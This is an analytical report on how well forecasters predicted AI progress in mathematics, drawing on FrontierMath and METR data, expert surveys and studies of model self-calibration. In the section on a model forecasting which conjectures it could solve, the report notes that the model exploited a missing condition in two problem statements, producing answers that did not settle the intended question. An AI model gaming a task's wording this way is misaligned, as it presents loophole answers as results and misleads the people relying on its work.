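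| June 2026 | about 87% | about 88% | corrected |
| September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | – | 98% | corrected |

The early Tier 4 scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the GPT-5.4 Pro scores come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the 98% figure.

Part of the leap in June 2026 came from corrections to the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an AI-assisted review in May flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of them. Errors in the answer key limit the highest possible score. If a third of the official answers are wrong, a mathematician who solves every problem correctly scores only 67%.

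One model's results suggest that the corrections made a large difference to scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* reports that the model, released in December 2025, scored 67% on what appears to be the corrected version of Tiers 1–3. By the end of that month, no model had scored above 40.7% on the original version.

The errors also distorted an estimate by Epoch AI. In October 2025, when models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* assumed that at most 10% of the problems had errors and concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach. Some of those problems may have seemed out of reach only because the answer key was wrong.

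OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see most of the problems and solutions, which might give its models an advantage. As a check, Epoch AI holds some of them back from OpenAI. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 42% on the held-back problems and 52% on the rest. In Tier 4, it scored 55% on the held-back problems and 25% on the rest. Chance could explain both differences.

### The same year from two starting points

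By the end of 2025, the score on Tiers 1–3 had risen from 2% to 40.7%. A forecaster who added the same 38.7 points for each following year would project 79% at the end of 2026 and an impossible 118% at the end of 2027.

Forecasters avoid this problem by working with odds. A score of p has odds of p/(1 − p), so 40.7% has odds of 0.407/0.593, or about 0.69. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, can rise forever without the score reaching 100%. If the log-odds rise by the same amount every year, the score follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top.

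On this scale, 2% is −3.89 and 40.7% is −0.38, a rise of 3.52. Adding the same rise again gives 3.14, which converts back to a score of 96%.

But o3 had already reached 24% in December 2024. From that starting point, the log-odds rose by only 0.78 during 2025, and the projection for the end of 2026 is 60%. Epoch AI's own test of o3 gives a third answer:

| Starting score | Log-odds at start | Rise during 2025 | Projection for end of 2026 |
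|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | −3.89 | 3.52 | 96% |
| 18.7% (o3, Epoch AI's test) | −1.47 | 1.09 | 67% |
| 24% (o3, OpenAI's test) | −1.15 | 0.78 | 60% |

By June 2026 the best models scored about 87%, already above the two lower projections. By September GPT-6 Astra had solved 98% of the harder Tier 4, and Epoch AI now lists a best score of 100% there. A model that can solve nearly all of Tier 4 should also solve nearly all of Tiers 1–3, so the late-2026 score is probably close to 96% and certainly far above 60%.

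The two main starting points are only weeks apart. Starting from 2% counts the jump to o3 as part of a normal year's progress, while starting from 24% treats it as a one-off. Choosing between them requires judging how often such jumps happen, which no formula can settle. The forecaster could reasonably have given a range from 60% to 96%, which is much less impressive than either figure alone. The AI Digest survey's respondents faced the same problem when o3 appeared midway through their forecasting period.

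The projection of 96% was also partly lucky, since it came from scores on a faulty test. If we replace the 40.7% with GPT-5.2's 67% on the corrected version but still start from 24%, the projection rises from 60% to 93%. But this mixes two versions of the test, and o3 would probably have scored above 24% on the corrected one, which would lower the projection. The starting score is also uncertain because the first scores came from an unfinished set of problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI did not complete the original 300 problems of Tiers 1–3 until 28 February 2025.

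### METR's time horizon

Geordie Williamson suggests judging the difficulty of a mathematical task by how long it takes a person, because research mathematics is among the slowest human activities. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses this kind of measure, mostly for software. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and pays them extra for speed or success. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, so if two people take one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. METR then gives the same tasks to AI models, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% success rate.

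The time horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It doubled about every seven months, or by a factor of about 3.3 per year.

METR found that progress in 2025 was consistent with this trend. It then revised the test in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), raising the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* uses the revised estimates to calculate that the horizon is now growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies already spend a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning and can no longer increase that share so quickly.

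Litt's biggest obstacle is tasks that take a person six months. Six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours, or 520 times o3's two-hour horizon in April 2025. Models would reach that length around the start of 2028 if the horizon grew tenfold a year, or around the middle of 2030 if it grew 3.3-fold a year.

Both dates come from extending the trend far beyond the data. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR gave its human testers at most eight hours. The tasks are also quite unlike a mathematical research project, in which the right question may be unclear for months. And completing a task half the time is a low standard. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents could reliably do coding tasks about half an hour long in early 2026.

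The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows how much a change of pace can affect a forecast. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. One of those first reasoning models, o1-mini, scored about 137. Adding 6 points a year to that score gives 149 for September 2026, but GPT-6 Astra scored 166 that month, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. The faster rate gives 165, but forecasters could not have known that rate in 2024.

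### Szegedy's two data points

In 2020 Christian Szegedy predicted that computers should surpass people at proving theorems by 2030. Szegedy extrapolated from just two events, computers surpassing people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. Yang-Hui He recalls that mathematicians took this as a joke, and now thinks the date was conservative.

The forecast came true in 2026, about four years early, if "surpass" means settling famous problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. If it means outperforming specialists in every field of mathematics, the outcome was still undecided in December 2026.

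The method deserves little of the credit. A straight line fits any two points, so two points can't be used to estimate how far the next one is likely to be from the line. Rounding to decades also matters, because computers won the famous matches in 1997 and 2016, and adding another 19 years gives 2035. The pattern also gave Szegedy no more reason to choose theorem proving as the next item than to choose another task, such as washing dishes.

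The same 2020 paper by Szegedy also proposed autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical writing into a language that a computer can check. Yang-Hui He considers autoformalisation one of the main reasons for the rapid progress of 2026. The proposal is a better reason to trust Szegedy's judgement than the date is, because it identifies a cause.

### Tasks on which AI scores zero

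*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that trends predict progress fairly well on tasks that AI can already do a little, but badly on tasks that it can't do at all. People who extrapolate tend to imagine future AI as a better version of the current kind. In 2013, an influential study of jobs assumed that computers would be most useful where a programmer could specify the rules, and neural networks soon proved it wrong. A 2016 list of what AI could and couldn't do did not mention mathematics, programming or answering questions.

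Erdil prefers to estimate how much computing power such tasks need, using the human brain as a guide. The brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second. Over thirty years, or about a billion seconds, that comes to 10^24 operations, and AI companies already use more than that to train a model. Erdil concludes that AI still lacks a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

To estimate when researchers will find one, Erdil assumes that the search will take between roughly 10^30 operations in total, a high estimate of what they had already used, and 10^45, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. Erdil also assumes that the search is equally likely to succeed in each of the fifteen tenfold steps between these figures. If the researchers' total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the steps, which gives a 20% chance of human-level AI. Erdil halves this to allow for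 errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher than 10%, because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

The answer depends heavily on the upper limit. Lowering it from 10^45 to 10^35 would raise the 20% to 60%, and we have little evidence for choosing between the two limits. The approach gives a reason to expect machines can do whatever brains do, including theory building, but it can't give a reliable date. Erdil was more successful in predicting which tasks would be automated early. He expected scientific reasoning to be relatively easy to automate, since evolution has not made people especially efficient at it, and progress in mathematics since March 2025 fits that prediction.

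Yang-Hui He recalls that in April 2025, scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4 were indistinguishable from zero. Seventeen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 98%. The method used above could not have forecast this rise, because the log-odds of 0% are minus infinity. But a forecaster could have seen some of it coming from Tiers 1–3, where scores on easier problems of the same kind were already rising.

Extrapolating from Tier 4 scores to open problems is less certain, because people already know the answers to the Tier 4 problems. Yang-Hui He concludes from the scores that AI can solve a typical well-defined research problem 90% of the time. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 problems that nobody had solved. Thomas Bloom chose them for interest and difficulty from the 652 open problems on his website. The systems had $300 of computing for each problem and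 had to write their proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

GPT-6 Astra solved 2% of these problems. If the odds of success rose as fast as they did on FrontierMath in 2025, AI would solve about half of them a year later. But the 2% is based on only two successes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 10%, and the projection could be anywhere from 22% to 79%. Progress might also stop after the easiest few problems if the rest are much harder.

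On Epoch AI's separate set of unsolved problems, which mathematicians graded by significance, AI had done better by autumn 2026. It had solved five of the 49 alone and another five together with people:

| Grade | Solved | Posed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 6 | 22 |
| Solid result | 2 | 18 |
| Major advance | 1 | 6 |
| Breakthrough | 1 | 3 |

The solution rate does not fall steadily as the problems become more significant, although the top two grades contain only nine problems in total. Mathematicians may also find it hard to predict which problems will be difficult for AI.

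AI may not yet have built any theories or posed any major conjectures. Yang-Hui He and colleagues proposed the Birch Test, named after the mathematician Bryan Birch, for judging discoveries by AI. To pass, the AI must make the discovery automatically, people must be able to state it as a conjecture, and it must be hard and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. Yang-Hui He knows of no major conjecture by AI that passes.

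Some AI-assisted discoveries have come close. One system found new relations among quantities that describe knots, but the researchers proved the relations themselves, leaving no open conjecture for the wider community to work on. Yang-Hui He and three co-authors used AI to find murmurations, a pattern in the statistics of certain equations that looks like a flock of starlings when plotted. Number theorists are still working on it, but people guided the discovery. If AI began to make similar discoveries without that guidance, its record of posing conjectures would no longer be at zero, and forecasters would have the start of a trend. Building a whole theory is harder than posing one conjecture, so the trend would be only a rough guide to AI's progress in building theories, as results on Tiers 1–3 were for Tier 4.

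### Smooth curves and checkable answers

Developers can predict one property of language models very well, their loss. It measures how much probability a model gives to the actual next word, or piece of a word, in a text, and a lower loss means better predictions. As Williamson explains, the loss typically follows a scaling law:

L(N, D) = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the amount of training data. L∞ is the loss that would remain even with perfect prediction, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If α were 0.1, for example, making the model ten times larger would reduce the second term by about 21%.

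The law predicts loss, not which problems a model can solve, and the two can improve at very different rates. Suppose, as an artificial example, that a proof has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the proof 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90%. Small, steady improvements in per-step accuracy would therefore look like a sudden new ability to anyone who tested only complete proofs. Real models can notice and correct their mistakes, which makes the relationship even harder to predict.

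The available benchmarks also cover only part of mathematics. A test with hundreds of problems needs answers that are quick to mark, so the answers in FrontierMath are numbers and formulas, not explanations or definitions. GPT-5.4 Pro appeared to solve one Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Finding such a paper is a useful research skill, but the score does not distinguish it from working out the mathematics.

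Scores may also rise faster than overall mathematical ability, because training favours answers that a computer can mark. First Proof uses human referees and covers proofs, but Williamson notes that it has not been running long enough to extrapolate from.

Good conventional tests are also running out. In May 2026, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued that designers of new reasoning benchmarks must give up at least one of four features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy marking, and problems that human experts still do better than AI. A test of theory building would have to give up both short tasks and easy marking. It would produce few scores, and slowly, so it would be a poor basis for estimating trends for years.

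### A model's forecasts of its own success

A forecaster could ask a model to predict which problems it will solve, instead of extending a trend. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tried this with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. On 12 August 2026, the model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses calculus to study shapes, and estimated its chance of solving each one. It was supposed to choose only open problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Many copies of the model then worked on the list until 1 September.

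The researchers excluded thirteen entries. Eight were already solved when the model made its forecasts, and it had wrongly described five of those as open. Three others were not clear true-or-false questions. In the last two, the model exploited the absence of a condition from the wording, so its answers did not settle the question mathematicians had meant to ask.

The model solved nine of the remaining 87 problems, or 10.3%, while its average forecast of 61.7% implied about 54 solutions. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% every time.

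| Stated chance | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

Part of the overconfidence may come from how the model chose the problems. If its estimates contain random errors, a list of the problems with the highest estimates will include many whose difficulty it underestimated. Khaitan and colleagues also found that it often mistook a promising first step for most of a proof. It estimated a 90% chance of solving one problem about surfaces of least area, but only reduced it to a set of inequalities it could not prove.

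The model was better at ranking the problems. When a problem it solved is paired at random with one it did not, the model had given the solved problem the higher chance about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with a limited budget would therefore have done better to start with the problems it ranked highest.

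The evidence for this is fairly weak, because a random ranking would put at least four of the nine solved problems in the top 17 about 7% of the time. The solutions were also not independent, since one argument settled two of the problems and another settled three.

The model's forecasts could be corrected by replacing each stated chance with the success rate in its band, so that 82.5% becomes 37.5%. But that rate comes from only three solutions out of eight, and the true rate in that band could plausibly be anything from 14% to 69%. The correction may also fail for other fields and newer models. Khaitan and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with Claude Fable 5.1, which would show whether a second model makes the same kind of error.

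## Why experts misjudged the limits

Most scored forecasts about AI in mathematics predicted too little progress. At least eight explanations are plausible, and several could be true at once. Much of the evidence for them is indirect because forecasters rarely wrote down their reasons.

### Judging the current system

A mathematician who asks a chatbot a research question and gets nonsense may conclude too quickly that language models are useless for research. The bad answer is evidence about only that model, and the next one may be much better.

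Williamson admits that as recently as 2024 he, like many others, predicted that mathematicians would not get useful answers from language models. He gives no reason, but he may have been judging the models of the time. Since then, he and four colleagues have used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and revises programs, to search for high-dimensional cubes inside a network of permutations. Overnight it found a program that beat all their earlier ones, and they needed several days to work out why it succeeded.

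Limits on current models can disappear quickly. In May, Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that models could produce proofs of at most three or four pages. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind thought ten-page proofs might come soon but said hundred-page proofs were beyond the models for now. Less than four months later, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper was 166 pages long.

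This explanation fits casual remarks better than scored forecasts. The Hypermind forecasters were predicting MATH scores up to four years ahead, so they had to think beyond the current model. They expected a large improvement but misjudged how fast it would come.

### Ranking tasks by human difficulty

People tend to assume that a task they find hard will also be hard for a machine. On that assumption, AI should learn research mathematics long after housework. But in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. AI researchers call this Moravec's paradox.

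In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) explains the paradox through evolution. The connections in a human brain hold roughly 100 terabytes of information, but the human genome holds only about 400 megabytes. Evolution therefore cannot have stored our skills in our genes and could only improve how the brain learns them. It had a very long time to do this for sight and movement, which animals need to survive, but little time for abstract reasoning.

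Erdil also explains that the paradox surprises us because we judge a task's difficulty by how far the best people outperform the typical person. Walking looks easy because nearly everyone does it well, while mathematics looks hard because one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another. In December 2024, Erdil predicted that the abstract parts of mathematics and science would be among the first tasks AI automated. Because this correct prediction came well before the results of 2026, it deserves more credit than an explanation invented afterwards.

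The 2016 survey of AI researchers partly supports the idea. According to Cotra and Piper, robotics advanced more slowly than the respondents expected, while language and programming advanced faster. Respondents expected AI to write simple sorting programs around 2026, but it did so in 2021. However, AI also advanced more slowly than expected at games, a standard example of something hard for people and easy for machines.

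In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected that nobody has ever tested the paradox. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. AI researchers seldom discuss either kind. If tasks were divided equally among the four combinations of easy and hard, human difficulty would have no correlation with machine difficulty. But researchers who discussed only the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other would see a perfect negative correlation.

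Narayanan thinks it matters more whether a task has fully specified rules, as chess does, or is open-ended, as law and scientific research are. He suggests that AI may reason poorly about open-ended tasks partly because nothing can check its answers quickly and accurately.

Narayanan's view and Erdil's lead to opposite forecasts for theory building. Mathematicians differ enormously in how well they build theories, so by Erdil's rule AI should learn to do it early. On Narayanan's account, AI should learn it late because nobody can check quickly whether a theory is good.

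How hard a task is for humans is still a fair guide to how hard it is for AI when the tasks are of the same kind. AI mastered school competitions before the Olympiad, and the Olympiad before famous open problems. The guide is much less reliable across different kinds of task, such as proving theorems and loading a dishwasher.

### Assuming that old problems need new ideas

When specialists have failed for decades to solve a problem, they often infer that it needs a new idea. Sometimes a known technique would work, but nobody has tried it.

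In April 2026 Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve a problem Erdős posed in 1966. The problem concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Castelvecchi reports that people who had tried the problem began by restating it in terms of probability. ChatGPT solved it in its original form. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, compared the solution to a chess opening that players had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention".

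Repeated failure is weaker evidence when everyone tries the same approach. Suppose a mathematician thinks there is a 50% chance that known techniques are enough to solve a problem, and that if they are, each serious attempt has a 20% chance of finding the right one. After ten independent failures, her estimate should fall from 50% to about 10%. But if all ten people used the same approach, their failures count for little more than one, and her estimate should fall only to about 44%.

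The evidence for this explanation comes from a few problems that AI solved, such as this one and the unit distance conjecture. Specialists may have been right that many of the other problems need new ideas, since OpenAI's October model made no publishable progress on about nine-tenths of the problems on its list.

The Unique Games proof suggests a different mistake. If it contains a completely new construction, as Moshkovitz judged, then anyone who thought the conjecture needed a new idea was right, but would have been wrong to assume that only a person could supply it. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Castelvecchi that a year earlier people had thought there might be "some fundamental obstruction" that kept language models from going beyond their training data.

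### Expecting AI to work at a human pace

A mathematician may work on one problem on and off for decades. Forecasters who use that pace as their baseline will expect AI to need decades too, even though a company can run thousands of copies of a model day and night.

There is no direct evidence that forecasters reasoned this way, but we can compare their numbers with the human record. The Clay institute announced its seven Millennium problems in 2000, and Perelman had posted a proof of one by 2003. That was still the only solution by mid-2025, which makes one in about 153 problem-years. At that rate, the chance of someone solving at least one of the six remaining problems is about 4% a year. The median LEAP expert's forecast for AI also works out at about 4% a year.

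The match may be a coincidence, because with only one solution, the human rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to about 20% a year.

Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis do not fit the explanation. In November 2025 the problem was 166 years old. A simple rule based only on its age gives it an even chance of remaining unsolved for another 166 years, until 2191. Metaculus users gave a median of 2059, so they already expected something to speed mathematics up.

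### Leaving out money and computing power

Forecasters may also have underestimated how much companies would spend on AI. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares forecasts from the 2022 tournament with Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which estimated when companies would have enough computing power to train an AI that could transform the economy.

The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Epoch AI estimates that a run had already cost more than that by 2023. Many participants had estimated current costs and multiplied them by a modest factor. Those with higher forecasts looked at company budgets or the cost of past megaprojects. The superforecasters' figures for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would grow by about 9% a year, compared with 32% in Cotra's model.

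Some of this error is excusable. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* points out that when the tournament ended in October 2022, it was unclear how much OpenAI was spending on GPT-4. But some participants relied on computer hardware data so old that they unknowingly predicted future prices higher than current ones.

Spending cannot be the whole explanation, because Cotra predicted its growth fairly well and her model still put human-level AI in the 2050s, which was probably too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error mainly to algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing needed for the same result. Cotra assumed, based mostly on a study of image classifiers, that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%.

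One forecaster expected computing power, adjusted for efficiency, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had warned in 2021 that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as bigger models. People who took this warning as a reason for pessimism may have overlooked how fast algorithms were improving.

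None of these figures measures mathematical ability. A forecaster could know exactly how much computing power a company would use and still have to guess which theorems its model could prove.

### Favouring the status quo

Most of the dramatic events that forecasters consider do not happen before the deadline, so forecasters usually do well to expect little change. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the rule of predicting no change beat the individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament. But expecting little change leads to bad forecasts when a field is changing fast.

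For one question, participants forecast how much more efficiently AI systems would learn to recognise images. Hadshar found that extending the current rate of improvement gave a higher forecast than the participants' average, because many of them assumed that the rate would fall. Some wrote that very high growth rates are hard to sustain.

For very unlikely events, superforecasters may have relied on a general impression. After the tournament, their median forecast of the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 3.75% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100. The later figure should have been at least as high, because the period to 2100 includes the period to 2070.

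Superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both AI and green technology, so they probably lean more towards the status quo. But this leaning cannot by itself explain why both groups underestimated AI, because both were too optimistic about green technology.

### Knowing the subject or knowing how to forecast

A good forecast of AI in mathematics requires knowledge of mathematics, machine learning and forecasting, and few people have all three. According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), experts are often poor forecasters in their own field, and a superforecaster's skill in one field doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

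No one kind of knowledge consistently produced better forecasts. In 2021 Steinhardt expected less progress on MATH than the Hypermind forecasters did, and he thought most of his colleagues in machine learning expected even less. A year later, however, he beat the Hypermind forecasters. Across all the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

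Combining knowledge of AI with knowledge of forecasting may improve predictions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks among the top forecasters, came 14th of 421 in the AI Digest survey. Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third. But two successes are weak evidence, because other specialists may have done badly.

Discussion between experts and superforecasters did not always improve the forecasts. A reader of Cotra and Piper's essay points out that experts in the 2022 tournament began with much higher estimates of future spending on training than the superforecasters did. The experts lowered their estimates after discussion, which will have made them less accurate if spending keeps growing as Cotra expects.

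None of the forecasting contests in this report scored research mathematicians as a group. Their experience may improve their forecasts less than one would expect. Litt told Castelvecchi that "we don't know what makes a human mathematician good at math", which makes it hard to judge whether a machine can acquire the same skill.

### Hopes and careers

Mathematicians who have built their careers on proving theorems may hope that machines will not take over the work. Several have told Williamson they expect the big AI companies to "give up on mathematics soon, and turn their attention elsewhere". He describes a widespread feeling that mathematics will then return to roughly what it has been for the past fifty years. He calls this wishful thinking and thinks it most rational to assume that AI will keep improving.

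A few conversations are weak evidence of a general bias, and the belief is not absurd. Jacob Hilton suggests in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* that companies have worked on mathematics largely because it is tractable and brings them research discoveries and publicity. Those benefits could shrink once AI has solved the most famous problems. But the companies had not lost interest by late 2026, when OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts and Anthropic's Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

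Motive is also a poor explanation for who was most pessimistic. Superforecasters had no careers in mathematics to protect, yet they gave AI a lower chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal than the experts did. AI researchers had professional reasons to be optimistic and still underestimated progress.

### When experts expect too much

Experts have also overestimated how quickly AI would progress. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) recalls predictions that self-driving cars would be common by 2020. She also quotes Claude Shannon, who in 1961 confidently expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. That same year, Shannon was more doubtful about problems requiring judgement.

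Mitchell attributes such overconfidence to four fallacies. One is treating success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus, Hubert's brother, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Another is assuming that tasks people find easy will be easy for machines, which makes people too optimistic about robots.

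Flattering names also mislead researchers. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about researchers who called part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested renaming it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood anything. Mitchell extends the complaint to benchmarks with names like "reading comprehension", which test only a small part of that ability. Finally, she argues that researchers wrongly treat intelligence as happening only in the brain, when much of human thought depends on the body and emotions.

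Melanie Mitchell's "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" warns against assuming that success on a narrow task is a first step toward general intelligence, and against naming benchmarks after the broad abilities they are meant to test. Both warnings apply to mathematics. GPT-6 Astra nearly mastered FrontierMath's "research-level" Tier 4 but solved very few open Erdős problems. Mitchell's other warning, that intelligence may depend on having a body, seems less relevant to proofs, as does Hubert Dreyfus's similar argument.

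Mitchell had already listed complex mathematical problems among the tasks that were relatively easy for machines, so the successes of 2026 do not refute her. But she also wrote that conversational companions had proved much harder to develop than people expected, and ChatGPT came out about a year and a half later.

### Why mathematics may come early

In 2025, after AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, Hilton argued that within four to eight years AI might be vastly superhuman at mathematics while still doing most office jobs worse than people. He defined "vastly superhuman" as being able to formally settle, in a couple of hours, any problem that a mathematician could prove or disprove in ten years.

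His main reason was that checking formal proofs takes little computation, so a model can make huge numbers of attempts and learn from the results. Researchers have built superhuman systems with relatively little effort where automatic feedback was easy to get, as in board games and video games. By contrast, an AI learning to run a business needs feedback from the real world, which can be slow and expensive.

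Hilton thought that sufficient scale would probably be enough if developers also had a way to generate a wide range of problems of gradually increasing difficulty and a reliable way to translate ordinary mathematics into formal language.

The difficulty of checking an AI's work could explain why people were too optimistic about self-driving cars and too pessimistic about mathematics. A car's mistakes on the road are dangerous, while a failed proof wastes only some computing time.

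Two of Hilton's readers raised objections. One suspected that the Olympiad systems had succeeded by learning to check informal proofs without translating them into formal language. If so, the same method might soon work for software and other tasks that are fairly easy to check, and mathematics would be less of a special case. Another had heard from mathematicians that the main bottleneck is deciding what to prove, which is much harder to check than a proof. If so, Hilton's argument applies to proving but gives little reason to expect AI to build theories early.

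A third reader quoted a February 2025 scenario by the writer L Rudolf L in which Google DeepMind solves a Millennium Prize Problem almost entirely with AI in 2025 or 2026. L Rudolf L expected rapid progress in mathematics because "you can just check the proof". The writer named the wrong company and gave no probability, but identified a plausible cause before the event.

### What the scores can tell apart

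Scores are most useful for testing these explanations when forecasters also predicted the supposed cause. The 2022 tournament asked about both spending and benchmarks, and superforecasters underestimated both. Experts gave higher forecasts for both, as we would expect if low spending forecasts led to low benchmark forecasts, or if the experts were simply more enthusiastic about AI. Researchers could separate these possibilities by checking whether participants who predicted higher spending also forecast the benchmarks more accurately than others who were equally optimistic about AI in general.

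The green-technology scores are also evidence against attributing every misjudgment to status quo bias. They are less decisive about expertise, since experts were sometimes more accurate than generalists and sometimes less. The 2016 survey gives some support to the idea that experts ranked tasks by how hard humans find them, although the results for games do not fit.

The other four explanations remain stories told afterwards. To test them, researchers would need forecasters to record more than a date or a probability:

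| Explanation | What forecasters should record in advance |
|---|---|
| Judging the current system | Separate forecasts for today's model and its successors |
| Assuming that old problems need new ideas | Which open problems they think known techniques could solve |
| Expecting a human pace | The past cases they used to choose a date |
| Hopes and careers | The outcome they want and what they stand to lose |

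Even with these records, the cases so far would be too few to tell eight causes apart. The surprises on MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad were closely related, and most of the proposed causes would have led forecasters to underestimate AI's performance on all three.

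## How to make a calibrated forecast of the remaining gap

A forecaster can put a probability on what AI will do next without knowing which of these explanations is right, but the forecast needs an event that a judge can check. One such event is that, by the end of 2029, at least 20 papers by mathematicians unconnected with an AI system's makers will have used a concept that the system proposed first. The probabilities in this worked example only illustrate how to build and revise a forecast, and a careful forecaster might choose quite different ones.

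### Splitting the gap into questions

*Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (Ord, 2026) divides mathematical work into numerical calculation, symbolic manipulation, proof, asking the right questions and opening new fields. Computers took over most of the calculation in the twentieth century and much of the manipulation after that, and AI is now automating proof. In August 2026, Ord found very little evidence either way about whether AI could ask the right questions or open new fields.

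An AI that is good at proving statements is not necessarily good at choosing which questions to ask. Ord points out that a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond, but worked through statements in no sensible order, would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out.

Each part of mathematical invention needs its own forecast. For asking questions, a forecaster could predict whether ten outside papers will study a conjecture that AI posed unprompted. For new fields, the forecaster could predict whether a named panel will credit AI with opening one by 2040. The example concerns concepts because a new definition is easier to date than a new field and shows more about theory building than another proof would.

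### What counts as a yes

Most of the wording exists to prevent a particular mistake:

| Words in the question | Rule for the judge | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| "concept" | A definition that others can use in new statements | Counting a trick that serves one proof |
| "proposed first" | Dated logs show it in the system's output before any person wrote it down | Crediting AI with its user's idea |
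| "use" | The paper needs the concept to state or prove a result | Counting papers that only mention it |
| "at least 20 papers" | Preprints count, with at most three from one research group | Counting one group's hobby |
| "unconnected" | No author works for an AI company | Counting a company's own publicity |

The threshold of 20 is a judgement call. HR's refactorable numbers attracted a few later theorems and remained a curiosity, so a threshold of two or three would be too low. A threshold of several hundred would mostly measure how fast mathematicians publish. AI also makes papers easier to write, so any count of them is weaker evidence. Tao cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. For example, a laboratory that wanted a "yes" could encourage outsiders to write the papers.

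The forecaster should also decide at the start whether existing ideas count. A model produced the determinant in OpenAI's October release with little human guidance, but so far it is only a step in one line of proofs. Long chains of theta lifts look more reusable, but Alpöge says he guided Claude to the right analogy, so a strict judge would not credit the AI with proposing them first.

Even a good concept may miss a forecast's deadline. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) recalls that Bernhard Riemann offered Carl Friedrich Gauss three lecture topics in 1853. The lecture Gauss chose introduced manifolds, spaces that can curve and can have any number of dimensions, and it changed geometry. But it was published only in 1868, after Riemann's death, and mathematicians did not treat manifolds with full rigor until the twentieth century. A forecasting question about Riemann's idea with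 a three-year deadline would have resolved "no".

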